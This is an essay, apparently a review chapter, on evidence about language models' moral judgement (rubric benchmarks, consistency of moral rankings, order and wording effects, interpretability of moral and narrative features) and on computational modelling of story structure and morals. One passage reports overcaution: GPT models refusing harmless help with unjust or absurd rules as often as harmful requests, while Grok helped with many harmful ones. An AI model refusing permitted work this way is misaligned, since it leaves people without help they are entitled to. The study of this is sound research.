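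A model may list the right features without basing its verdict on them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite the earlier study of distractors, which found that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. If both results hold, a distraction may change a model's conclusion without changing the features it lists.

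The evidence is more limited outside text. A video of a kitchen shows hundreds of things that don't matter, and no writer has picked out the few that do. In 2025, models did far worse than people on EgoNormia, a test of judging what to do in first-person video. Lazar thinks many of its multiple-choice questions have no clear right answer. His group has labelled 190 clips for an alternative test but doesn't yet have human scores to compare with the models'.

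### Weighing

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well models reason about a dilemma, whichever side they take. Experts in moral philosophy, 53 in all, wrote criteria for what a good analysis of each of 1,000 dilemmas should include or avoid. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user wonders whether to force it down. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, weighted from +3 for critically important to −3 for critically harmful. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, checks which criteria an answer meets.

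The score is roughly the share of the total weight that an answer earns. Suppose a rubric for the orchard story gave +3 for considering the promise, +2 for considering the grandchildren, +1 for suggesting that somebody else might tend the trees, and −3 for advising the old man to deceive the daughter. An answer that discussed the promise and the grandchildren and didn't recommend deceit would earn 8 of the 9 points (3 + 2 + 3), or 89%.

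Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, GPT-oss, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. They focused on the thinking traces, which the models write before they answer. The models satisfied 72% to 86% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. They were much worse at explaining how different considerations bear on one another, scoring from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65% for Qwen3-235B. In a case about chess lessons, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not identify that students who rely on an AI tutor may think less for themselves and so play worse in the coming tournament. Lazar puts the best scores for the models' final answers at about 60 to 70%.

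Lazar objects that a score of 60 or 70%, though it sounds poor, means little without a human score on the same task. *MoReBench* contains a partial one. To check the rubrics, two groups of experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. The analyses meant to be high quality averaged only 0.53 and 0.55. The comparison is rough, because the first group had to argue for an assigned conclusion and longer answers tend to meet more criteria. Still, it suggests that a good human analysis also misses many of the rubric's criteria.

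Zhu and Lazar therefore asked seven models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done. They used the same automated judge to check how much of the experts' rubrics the models' rubrics captured.

| Model | Its answers, scored by the experts' rubrics | Share of the experts' rubrics captured by its own |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
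| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

So the models can name most of what the experts named if someone asks them for a list. An answer to a user is different, because a sensible adviser doesn't mention everything she can think of. But the scores in the last column barely differ between a frontier model and a small, old one, and Mistral 7B even scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perhaps small models recognise moral considerations nearly as well as large ones. Or perhaps the test is too easy, since a long list of general points will cover much of any expert's list, and this measure doesn't penalise irrelevant points.

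Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the experts or only the models made. In the 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed to have the most points of their own, eleven models still added 5,748 points that the experts lacked, while the experts had 2,542 that the models lacked. Nearly half of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Someone could follow that advice and still overlook the grandchildren. The two sides had similar numbers of extra points about consequences, with 917 from the experts and 878 from the models. The models mentioned dignity in 50 of their extra points, and the experts in 4 of theirs.

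Next, Zhu and Lazar changed the scoring. Under the *MoReBench* instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, not just one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to flag criteria that seemed to break this rule and propose more general versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the proposals. They rewrote 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria. The average score of 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1, rose from 70.9% to 89.3%, although their answers were unchanged.

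Scores should rise when criteria become easier to meet, so the increase shows how much the original figure depended on wording, but it doesn't establish that 89% is the true one. GPT-5.4 also helped rewrite the exam it was then graded on. Models' scores differ even less on the new version than on the old one, with the small Gemma 3 4B scoring 89.0% and GPT-5.4 scoring 89.9%.

Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a rubric can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it, and that they have no human scores for the original task. They limit their claim to structured dilemmas, and accept that a model might write good rubrics but fail where it has to find out for itself what matters. They also don't claim to show that models judge for the right sort of reasons. Their reanalysis is a good answer to anyone who cites the original scores as proof that models reason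 badly. It is much weaker evidence that models weigh considerations well, because someone can list both the promise and the grandchildren without knowing how to compare them.

A more direct test of weighing would be to strengthen one consideration by degrees and check whether the model's choice changes accordingly. Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury ran a similar test. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that differ only in the amount of whatever makes it good or bad. A ladder for the orchard might run from one year of tending the trees to seven. The model compares each version 20 times with a fixed alternative, such as a gift to a hospital. If it weighs the years consistently, it should choose the orchard at least as often as the years increase.

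The best models scored between 70 and 80% on this test. GLM 4.5 Base, a model without the usual training as an assistant, scored 10%. The models could put the seven versions themselves in the right order about 97% of the time. They could tell that seven years is more than six, but their choices didn't always reflect this when they had to weigh the years against something else. Some of the failures may be due to chance, because 20 comparisons give only a rough estimate of how often a model prefers something.

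### Reaching a verdict

Sometimes the best response to a moral question is to say that one doesn't know enough yet to judge. In the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues, four of the six models identified missing information better than people did. With the unfamiliar cases, only Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than people.

A good judge also has to recognise when a rule isn't binding, which McDowell thought no rulebook could settle. Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Lazar tested language models on this by asking them for help in getting around rules. In some cases the rule was unjust or absurd, or came from somebody without the authority to make it, and helping would harm nobody. In the control cases, a refusal was clearly justified.

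Lazar reports that the GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions. Grok made the opposite mistake, helping with the harmless requests but also with many of the obviously harmful ones. Claude and Gemini did noticeably better at telling the cases apart, though they too sometimes defended rules that didn't deserve it. (He names the families but not the versions.)

This experiment is more direct evidence of competence than a rubric score. If a model gives the same answer whether or not the rule is unjust, the injustice can't be the reason for its answer. But a model might understand why a rule is absurd, and even explain it accurately, yet refuse to help because its developers trained it to be cautious. Lazar favours this explanation.

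### Whether the verdicts fit together

Suppose someone thinks it is worse to set traps for stray cats than to give a student a bad grade out of dislike, and worse to give the bad grade than to joke abroad about the stupidity of one's own country. Then she ought to think that trapping cats is worse than the joke. This property is transitivity. If $x \succeq y$ means that $x$ is at least as wrong as $y$, it requires that

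$$x \succeq y \ \text{ and } \ y \succeq z \quad\text{imply}\quad x \succeq z.$$

If someone also thought the joke was worse than trapping cats, her judgments would form a circle, and no set of wrongness scores for the three acts could match all her choices.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for such circles in GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each vignette described an act that broke one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being, and the model had to say which of two acts was worse. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles with six groups of vignettes, from severe to mild, and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. They could read the probability that the model assigned to each answer, so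 they didn't have to ask the same question many times.

Since the answers are probabilities, there is more than one way to be transitive. Wasson and colleagues used three standards:

- *A weak ranking.* Some ranking of the seven acts exists such that, in every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked act as worse with a probability of at least one half. Of the 60 sets, 36 met this standard.
- *A firm ranking.* The probability is at least nine tenths in every pair. Only 8 sets met this one, and 6 of them came from GPT-5.2.
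- *A mixture of rankings.* The model behaves like a committee that picks a member at random to answer each question, where every member has a fixed ranking. Only 13 sets met this standard.

The committee standard allows some circular preferences. If three members rank three acts as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, even though each member's ranking is consistent. But if a model always puts A above B and B above C, the standard requires it to always put A above C. If it puts A above C only half the time, no committee of consistent members could produce its answers.

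Far more of the sets fit a ranking (36 out of 60) than would be expected from random choices. There are 2,097,152 ways to choose the worse act in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24%, fit a ranking. So the models' choices have a good deal of structure, though it is often weak.

The effect of the order is harder to excuse, because where an act appears on the page has nothing to do with how bad it is. When the researchers swapped the two acts in each pair, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 out of 30 comparisons. A change could be as small as two neighbouring principles trading places, but some were drastic. In one group of vignettes, a woman swerved her car to run over a squirrel on purpose, breaking the principle of physical care. Grok ranked this as the worst of the seven acts before the swap and the second least bad after it.

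These problems largely disappear in the averages. After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, every model except Llama 4 satisfied both the weak and the committee standard. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Averaging over the two orders may be a fair way to cancel an irrelevant influence, but a person who asks for advice puts the options in one order and gets the answer for that order.

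Wasson and colleagues treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values, since a program could rank acts by the length of their descriptions and be perfectly transitive. Some philosophers would say it isn't necessary either. If two wrongs can be on a par in Chang's sense, a person may have no complete ranking, and her choices may be circular when she is forced to choose. This might excuse circular choices among close cases, but not a reversal caused by the order of the options. The models also had to answer with their reasoning switched off, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether they would do better with it on.

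Irrelevant labels have had even larger effects, at least in an older model. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a study based on the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The study had inferred models' preferences, such as saving the young over the old, from their choices between "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg reproduced its results for LLaMA2-7B-chat with 50,000 scenarios, then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

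They also found that the original scenarios spread the groups unevenly across the two labels, Case 1 and Case 2, so a habit of picking one label can look like a value. If a program always picks Case 2, and Case 2 spares the old people in 60% of the scenarios, the program will seem to prefer the old, although it never takes age into account. In a balanced set of scenarios, some models' preferences vanished. LLaMA2-7B-chat dates from 2023 and is weak evidence about current models, but any study that infers values from multiple-choice answers has to rule out a habit of picking one label.

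Grammar can also interfere with models' moral judgments. A 2026 experiment changed only the pronouns and similar markers in short descriptions of conduct. Models from the GPT, Grok, Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families were more likely to call the conduct fair when it was described in the third person than in the second. They also favoured non-binary people over men.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found, in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed stronger omission bias than a sample of Americans. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm that results from acting. Most of the models, unlike the people, were also biased towards answering "no". Such a model might answer "no" when asked whether the old man should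 sell the orchard, and "no" again when asked whether he should keep it. The researchers compared models with and without the later stages of training and concluded that both biases probably come from training them as chatbots.

A preference for inaction could be a moral view, since many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But a preference for the word "no" has no such moral basis, so the wording must have determined at least some of these verdicts. Wording sways people too, so the size of these effects and the fact that some occur only in models are better evidence that models differ from people than the fact that the effects exist.

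All these experiments change something that shouldn't matter, for example by replacing pears with plums. A competent judge should also respond to changes that do matter. For *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started from 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer then rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with the decision-maker's own family.

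The study covered 22 models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, including Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 8B. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 usually kept to the rule. Changes to the dilemmas nearly always made a model more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Initially strict models shifted about as much as the others. Switching on reasoning made little difference.

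A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of similar size but in a different order. People moved most when the victims were family (12 points), then when the suffering was vivid (11), and least when the benefits were explicit (8), which was the change that moved most models furthest. How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably predict whether it would respond to the changes as they did. OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B matched people's verdicts on only 35% of the original dilemmas, yet its shifts were closer to theirs than most models' were, except when the victims were family. These figures are rough because the survey covered only 20 dilemmas.

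It is unclear which of these shifts count in a model's favour. Many people think a parent has special reasons to save her own child, and on that view a verdict should take the family tie into account. But if the story already implied that the hostages would live, saying so explicitly adds no new reason. A judge who changed her mind at that point had either overlooked the benefit before or was giving too much weight to whatever the text emphasised. The experiment shows that models respond to more than the bare rule, but not whether they respond to reasons or to emphasis.

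### Explaining

Models usually explain their verdicts fluently. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg developed a well-known six-stage scheme for grading such explanations in people. In his most famous dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug that he can't afford. Kohlberg was more interested in people's reasons than in whether they thought Heinz should steal it. At the lowest stage, people talk about punishment. In the middle stages, where most adults fall, they appeal to what others expect or to the law. At the highest, they appeal to rights and principles that can be used to criticise the law.

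In 2026 researchers used this scheme to grade more than 600 answers by 13 language models to six classic dilemmas. Nearly all the answers fell into the two highest stages, whatever the model's size. But some models repeatedly gave a justification that didn't match the action they chose, as if they had argued that a life outweighs any right to property and then advised Heinz not to steal.

The high grades are weak evidence of moral reasoning. The facsimile problem is acute here because Kohlberg's dilemmas and sample answers to them have been in textbooks for decades. The mismatches are more informative. If a model's explanation supports one action but the model chooses the other, the explanation doesn't describe what produced the choice, at least in that case. A match would be less conclusive, since a model could choose first and then write whatever reasons fit, as Haidt thinks people do most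 of the time.

A model's thinking trace may be a better record of its reasons than its final explanation, so Chiu and colleagues compared the two. After they corrected for length, models with better traces tended to have better final answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.47) and, with only 14 models, could have been due to chance. Without the correction, it was about 0.21. For some commercial models, they could see only a summary of the trace.

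### Moral concepts inside the model

Researchers can also look for moral concepts in a model's activations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. It uses Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few types such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each type, the researchers looked for a direction in the activations, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did for desperation.

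They repeated the search at each layer of both models. The types became distinguishable in an orderly way from layer to layer, and the pattern fit how people classify the same texts. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features corresponded fairly clearly to a single type of concern.

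When the researchers used these directions and features to steer the models, the answers shifted as expected. For instance, strengthening care moved the answers towards care. So these representations help cause the answers, at least in two small models.

The same internal direction affects answers to many different questions, which counts against the idea that a model only looks up each dilemma among the texts it has seen. It is weaker evidence that the model applies the concept correctly. A direction for harm might respond to the word "kill" both in a story about a murder and in a review that praises a comedian for killing it on stage, and steering with that direction would still change the model's answers. To show that the model applies the concept correctly, researchers would have to find that the representation is active when somebody gets hurt, including in stories with no violent words,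 and that removing the representation changes the verdict.

Sauter and Schirmer found a direction linked to how far a model's choice moves when the context changes. They used it for steering, adding or subtracting it to make the model more or less sensitive to context. They suggest that a legal system might need to keep strictly to the rules, while a personal assistant might need to give more weight to relationships. A developer could use this method to set how much weight a model gives to the hostages being one's own family, but would need another way to find out how much weight is right.

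## Modelling the shape and moral of a story

Most tests of moral judgement give a language model a situation and ask for a verdict. A reader of the orchard story also recognises what kind of story it is. She has met the faithful steward before, in stories about servants who guard a house until its owner returns and soldiers who raise a dead comrade's child, and the resemblance may make her feel the scene at the gate more strongly. A program might learn to detect an archetype if it is a structure that many stories share, but the text may not be enough if the archetype depends partly on the reader.

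### Patterns of plot

In *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928), the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp compared about a hundred fairy tales and reduced their plots to 31 kinds of event, such as the hero leaving home or receiving a magical object. He called these functions. Propp classified an event by its place in the plot, so a tsar who gives the hero an eagle and a sorcerer who gives him a boat perform the same function if each gift carries him to another kingdom. A tale may leave out many functions, but Propp thought the ones it includes nearly always come in the same order.

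This is a bold claim, because ten different events can come in 3,628,800 orders and Propp's scheme allows only one, though many of the others make no sense, since a hero can't come home before he leaves. A good fit supports the scheme only if the analyst labels the events without looking at the predicted order. An analyst who is free to call a gift either a magical aid or a reward can usually find a labelling that fits.

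Propp's scheme is definite enough to program, and the linguist Joseph Grimes did so in about 1960. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) describes how his program picked some of the functions at random, put them in Propp's order and filled in ready-made templates in English or Spanish. A computer of that time could therefore produce the part of a fairy tale that Propp had described, but it had no information about why a hero's return home matters.

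Later theorists proposed broader patterns that are harder to define precisely. Frye sorted plots into comedy, romance, tragedy and irony, and linked each to a season. Joseph Campbell, an American scholar of myth, argued in *The Hero with a Thousand Faces* (1949) that hero myths everywhere tell one story, in which the hero leaves the ordinary world, goes through an ordeal and returns with something of value to others. The orchard story fits this pattern if the promise is the departure, the eleven years are the ordeal and the walk home is the return, but the pattern is so broad that an ordinary event such as a visit to the dentist fits it nearly as well.

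The folklorist Barre Toelken complained that Campbell cited the myths that suited his pattern and left out equally good ones that didn't. Each of these theorists also drew on a limited range of stories. Propp's tales were all Russian, Frye worked mainly with the Bible, classical myth and Western literature, and Campbell's heroes are mostly men. A traditional four-part East Asian form, called *kishōtenketsu* in Japanese, depends on an unexpected shift in the third part and doesn't need a hero's struggle.

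Another problem with Jung's idea that archetypes are inherited is that stories could resemble one another for other reasons. Travellers carry them from place to place, and people everywhere have parents, make promises and die. Evidence for inheritance would have to be a detailed pattern that neither contact nor shared circumstances could explain. Even if Jung was right, a program could learn which images move people by studying the stories they have told and written.

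Researchers could reduce the vagueness and the selection by writing down in advance what counts as a faithful steward, having several people independently label a mixed set of stories, and checking how far they agree. They could then test whether a model labels the stories as well as people do.

### Emotional arcs

The novelist Kurt Vonnegut proposed a simpler kind of structure in a master's thesis that the University of Chicago rejected. He drew stories as lines that rise when the hero's fortunes improve and fall when they worsen. In *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes* (2016), Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues looked for such lines in 1,327 books, mostly fiction, from the online library Project Gutenberg.

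Their program slides a window of 10,000 words through each book. At each position, it looks up the words in a list that rates them for happiness from 1 to 9 and averages their ratings. The successive averages form the book's emotional arc.

A toy version uses three windows and a list of six words. *Friend*, *lovely*, *home* and *smile* score 8, and *dies* and *debt* score 2.

| | Beginning | Middle | End |
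|---|---|---|---|
| The steward | An old man promises a friend that he will look after her lovely orchard. | She dies, and he sells his field to pay off the orchard's debt. | Her daughter comes home, and he gives her the key with a smile. |
| The swindler | An old man makes a friend of the woman who owns a lovely orchard. | She dies, and he forges papers that show a debt. | He takes the orchard from her daughter and goes home with a smile. |
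| Score of both | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Add a third story, about a poor girl who gradually grows rich, with scores of 2, 5 and 8. The next step is to subtract each story's own average, so that only the shape of its arc remains, and to write the stories as the rows of a matrix $A$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&-4&2\\2&-4&2\\-3&0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

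The two rows of the last matrix are the basic shapes, one a fall followed by a rise and the other a steady rise. The matrix before it gives the amount of each shape in each story. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds such shapes automatically, scales them to the same length and ranks them by how much of the variation they account for. In this example the squared entries of $A$ add up to 66, and the fall-then-rise shape accounts for 48 of that, or 73%.

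Real books mix many shapes, and a negative amount of a shape turns it upside down. Reagan and colleagues found that the first three shapes and their upside-down versions correspond to six familiar arcs: a rise ("Rags to riches") and a fall ("Tragedy"); a fall then a rise ("Man in a hole") and a rise then a fall ("Icarus"); and a rise, fall and rise ("Cinderella") and a fall, rise and fall ("Oedipus").

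The number six is less remarkable than it sounds, because the same decomposition also gives a slope, then a curve with one bend, then a curve with two when applied to a large number of random walks, which move up or down by chance at every step and have no plot. Reagan and colleagues compared the books with word-shuffled versions and computer-generated nonsense rather than with random walks. The real books had much stronger arcs, so authors do group happy words together and unhappy words together, in long stretches. But this doesn't show that human storytelling favours these six shapes over those that any slowly changing curve would produce.

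Reagan and colleagues report that three methods led them to the same six arcs, but a clustering method picked out four of them, and a neural network that groups similar curves found five. Some of the best examples of the arcs have no single plot. Among the books closest to "Icarus" are *Battle-Pieces and Aspects of the War*, Herman Melville's Civil War poems, and Lafcadio Hearn's *Shadowings*, a miscellany of tales and essays.

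The first two rows of the toy matrix are identical, although one man stays loyal to a dead friend and the other robs her daughter. No later step can distinguish them, because the moral difference was lost when the program replaced the sentences with scores. The word "smile" scores 8 regardless of who is smiling or what he has done. Reagan and colleagues say that an arc gives no direct information about a story's plot or intended meaning, so this limitation is an objection only to people who treat an arc as an archetype.

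An arc is also a poor guide to narrative weight. Reagan and colleagues note that the arc of the last Harry Potter book does not show emotional moments that last only a sentence or a paragraph, such as a first kiss. If the line about the gate had ten words and each scored 4 points above the average, it would raise the average score of a 10,000-word window by 0.004.

### Whether word scores measure feeling

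The windows have to be long because word lists are unreliable on short passages. Reagan's doctoral thesis, *Towards a science of human stories* (2017), tested six lists on film reviews. The one that did best on whole reviews did worse than guessing on single sentences. Reagan points out that a sentence needn't share the tone of its review, so this test was somewhat unfair. Still, most of the lists needed roughly 10,000 words of reviews to tell positive from negative with 90% accuracy.

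Some of the errors are systematic. Some lists count "war" and "horror" as negative even when a critic is praising a war film or a horror film. In books from the 1940s, "great" was among the words that most affected the scores, probably in part because people were writing about the Great War and the Great Depression. A longer window doesn't remove errors like these when they recur throughout a text.

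The literary scholar Matthew Jockers faced similar problems in 2014, when he proposed using sentiment scores to detect the plots of novels. Annie Swafford objected that his software scored phrases such as "not happy" incorrectly, and that its smoothing could add bends that weren't in the scores. *SentimentArcs* (2021) recounts that Jockers refined the software in discussion with her and other scholars.

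A language model can read "not happy" correctly, so it might trace a story's emotional arc better. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rate short stories for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust, on a scale from 0 to 10, after every sentence. In one story, the hero falls into a hole and finds frightened creatures trapped further down. The happiness rating dropped when he fell, the sadness rating rose when he found the creatures, and both changes reversed when he rescued them.

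Next, the researchers gave the model only the story, without asking about emotions, and tried to predict its ratings from its activations. On new stories, a linear formula came within about 0.09 of the model's own ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering the activations towards an emotion changed the ratings as expected. So this model's activations represent a story's emotional tone even when the prompt doesn't ask about it. The study doesn't show how well the model's ratings match those of people reading the same stories, which were computer-generated. The model also rated each story as a whole rather than for each character, and the swindler's story ends happily for him but terribly for the daughter.

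### Drawing the moral

A program that states the moral of a story needs details that the arc leaves out. For the steward it might write "A promise outlives the person who received it", and for the swindler "Beware of friends who admire your property". Guan, Liu and Huang (2022), in *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories*, argue that the program has to grasp abstract ideas such as loyalty, follow how the events are connected, and recognise which conduct the story presents as good. They collected Chinese and English stories with morals, and found that the models of the time had difficulty matching stories to morals and writing either.

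Models have since improved. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) cites Hobson and colleagues (2024), among others, as showing that language models can write plausible morals for texts in languages such as English and Chinese. Unlike summarising, stating a moral requires the program to turn particular events into a general lesson that the text may never spell out.

A plausible moral is only modest evidence, though, because several morals usually fit. "Don't let a duty to the dead cost you the living" also suits the steward's story, if his grandchildren are in it. *Lessons Without Borders?* notes that readers from different cultures may draw different lessons from the same narrative, so it examines whether models reproduce the variation in people's answers. This is a better test than comparison with one correct moral, because a model that always gave the most popular lesson would look accurate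 on each story but miss the range of lessons people draw.

Many fables come with a moral attached, which makes a model's answer easier to check, but fables are also easy to memorise. *MORABLES* (2025) tested models on fables and their morals. Only the largest models reached high accuracy, and even they gave inconsistent answers when the researchers changed the form of the question. Tests with altered fables also showed that the models relied partly on memory and on an answer's position in the list. For example, a model trained on many copies of "The Tortoise and the Hare" can give the usual lesson about steadiness even for a version in which the tortoise cheats. The results date from September 2025, so they don't show how well the newest models would do.

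### Predicting what readers will feel

*Social Story Frames* (Mire, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) models the reader's response more directly. It divides that response into ten parts, including what readers think the author wants, why they think the events happened, how they judge the characters, what moral they draw, and what they feel about the story and the way it is told. It applies this scheme to 6,140 stories from Reddit.

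A language model takes a story, a summary of the conversation around it and a description of the community, and writes a sentence about how readers there would probably respond, for example that they would feel sorry for someone whose garden had been destroyed. A second model sorts these sentences into categories. Mire and colleagues trained both models, each a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on the output of larger models.

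To check the first stage, they asked Americans to imagine the readers of a given community and rate the predicted responses. 278 people rated the predictions of GPT-4o, the larger model, and 104 rated the smaller model's. At least 94% of the ratings were "plausible" or better, and at least 78% were "somewhat likely" or "very likely". These are good results, but a bland prediction can also score well. "Readers will feel sympathy" is plausible for almost any sad story and wouldn't distinguish the scene at the gate from a story about a lost suitcase. The raters were also guessing what other people would feel, so a closer test would compare the predictions with what actual readers reported.

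For the second stage, two of the researchers independently labelled the same sentences. The labels they both chose made up, on average, 73% of all the labels that either chose, and about 52% on the part of the ten where they agreed least. The small model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.99 for judgements of characters but 0.65 for morals, its lowest score on the ten parts. GPT-4.1 scored 0.75 on morals.

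The 0.99 measures how well the model recognised that a sentence such as "readers will admire him" expresses a positive judgement, not how well it judges characters itself. Morals were harder to classify, partly because the categories are abstract. A lesson about staying loyal to a dead friend might belong under care for others or respect for tradition.

The result most relevant to archetypes comes from Mire and colleagues, who built a measure that compares stories by the responses they are predicted to draw from readers. In a small test with 50 items, it agreed with human judgements of which stories had a similar purpose and effect 74% of the time, while a standard measure of similar wording and topic agreed 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. By the new measure, a forum about make-up and a forum about building computers use stories in much the same way, since people in both describe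 their problem in detail and ask for reassurance. So a program can detect at least some likenesses between stories that have little to do with their subject, though how far this extends to archetypes such as the steward or the betrayer is unknown.

### Story features inside a model

If a model's representation of stories depends on particular parts of its network, disabling those parts should impair its handling of stories more than of other texts. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, using three small models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

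They began by measuring *narrativity*, the degree to which a text is story-like. A language model rated 13,530 short texts from 1 to 5 on agency (whether characters act and experience things), the ordering of events, and the vividness of the story's world, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. They then looked for components that were more active in more story-like texts. The clearest were features found by sparse autoencoders. In Llama, 1,211 features, about 0.1% of the total, met their standard.

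To test whether these features affect the models' output, the researchers switched them off together, which is called *ablation*, and measured how much worse each model became at predicting the next token in 394 other texts that people had rated. In all three models, the more story-like a text was, the more ablation worsened predictions, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.86. Switching off equal numbers of random features produced correlations close to zero.

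Ablation also changed what the models wrote. The researchers asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle. Normally, it wrote about somebody who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. Without the features linked to agency, it wrote repair instructions. Switching off those features lowered the average agency rating of Llama's stories by 2.38 points, from 4.05. Switching off 1,211 random features, nearly three times as many, lowered the rating by only 0.06.

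The models also got worse at choosing a sensible ending for a four-sentence English story. Compared with random ablation, Gemma lost 9.1 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 82.7%, and Llama lost 6.4 from 85.0%. Neither model had a comparable loss on elementary science questions, so it is unlikely that the ablation had just damaged the models generally. In Russian, Chinese and Hindi, however, only Gemma showed a clear loss from ablating these features.

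The findings only partly match theories of narrative. Switching off the agency features damaged the ordering of events more than switching off the event features did, and the features linked to the story's world had no special effect on the order. Some features respond mostly to full stops and the ends of sentences, according to their automatically generated descriptions, so part of the findings may reflect punctuation. Liu and colleagues add that their causal claims apply to sets of features, not to individual ones.

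The experiment is good evidence that these models represent something general about stories, not just particular plots. It doesn't bear on moral meaning, because the steward's story and the swindler's would have about the same narrativity. An experiment on moral meaning would look for features that respond differently to the two men. If ablating those features made the model describe both men with equal admiration while it still wrote proper stories, the features would be part of how the model represents what a story is morally about.

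### What the reader brings

In 1984 the communication scholar Walter Fisher argued that people judge a story by whether it is coherent, which he called narrative probability, and whether it rings true given what they know from their own lives, which he called narrative fidelity. Judging fidelity includes judging the story's values. Readers ask what the story treats as worth doing, what would follow from living that way, and whether their own experience and the lives of people they admire support those values.

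Asking a model to choose the sensible ending of a story roughly tests narrative probability. Fidelity depends on the particular reader. Suppose a woman's father spent her childhood caring for his parish and was hardly ever home. She may find the orchard story perfectly coherent and still be angry with the old man at the gate, because she knows how such promises can hurt a family.

The critic E. D. Hirsch distinguished a text's *meaning*, which he thought stays the same, from its *significance*, the relation between that meaning and something else, such as a reader's life. If significance is a relation, nobody can compute it from the text alone, any more than they can compute the distance between two towns from the position of one. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer went further and held that tradition shapes understanding itself, because readers bring inherited expectations to a text. For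 example, a reader from a community where grandparents' first duty is to their grandchildren may consider an old man in a story negligent even if other readers consider him faithful.

This is a good objection to any program that assigns a single weight based on the text alone. Suppose six of ten readers rate the weight of the gate scene at 9, and the other four, who share the woman's anger, find it false and rate it at 3. The average is 6.6, which describes none of them. Mire and colleagues, whose models predict the likely responses of groups, accept a version of this limit. They expect the models to do worse where reactions are polarised or personal.

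But a program can take more than the text as input. If it also had the woman's account of her father, it might predict her anger, as a friend who knew her history might. A friend who didn't know it would probably misjudge her reaction, and nobody would conclude that the friend lacked moral intuition. So the dependence on readers makes the modelling problem larger but doesn't show that it is unsolvable. A story can also ring true because it flatters a reader's prejudices, so ringing true is not always a sign of insight.

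Prediction can't supply everything in Fisher's idea. When the woman asks whether the story rings true, she is comparing it with her life and deciding whether to accept its values. A language model can compare the story with a vast record of other people's lives. This may be enough to judge whether the story is true to human experience in general, but the model can't compare it with its own life unless it has one.

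### The ethical resonance hypothesis

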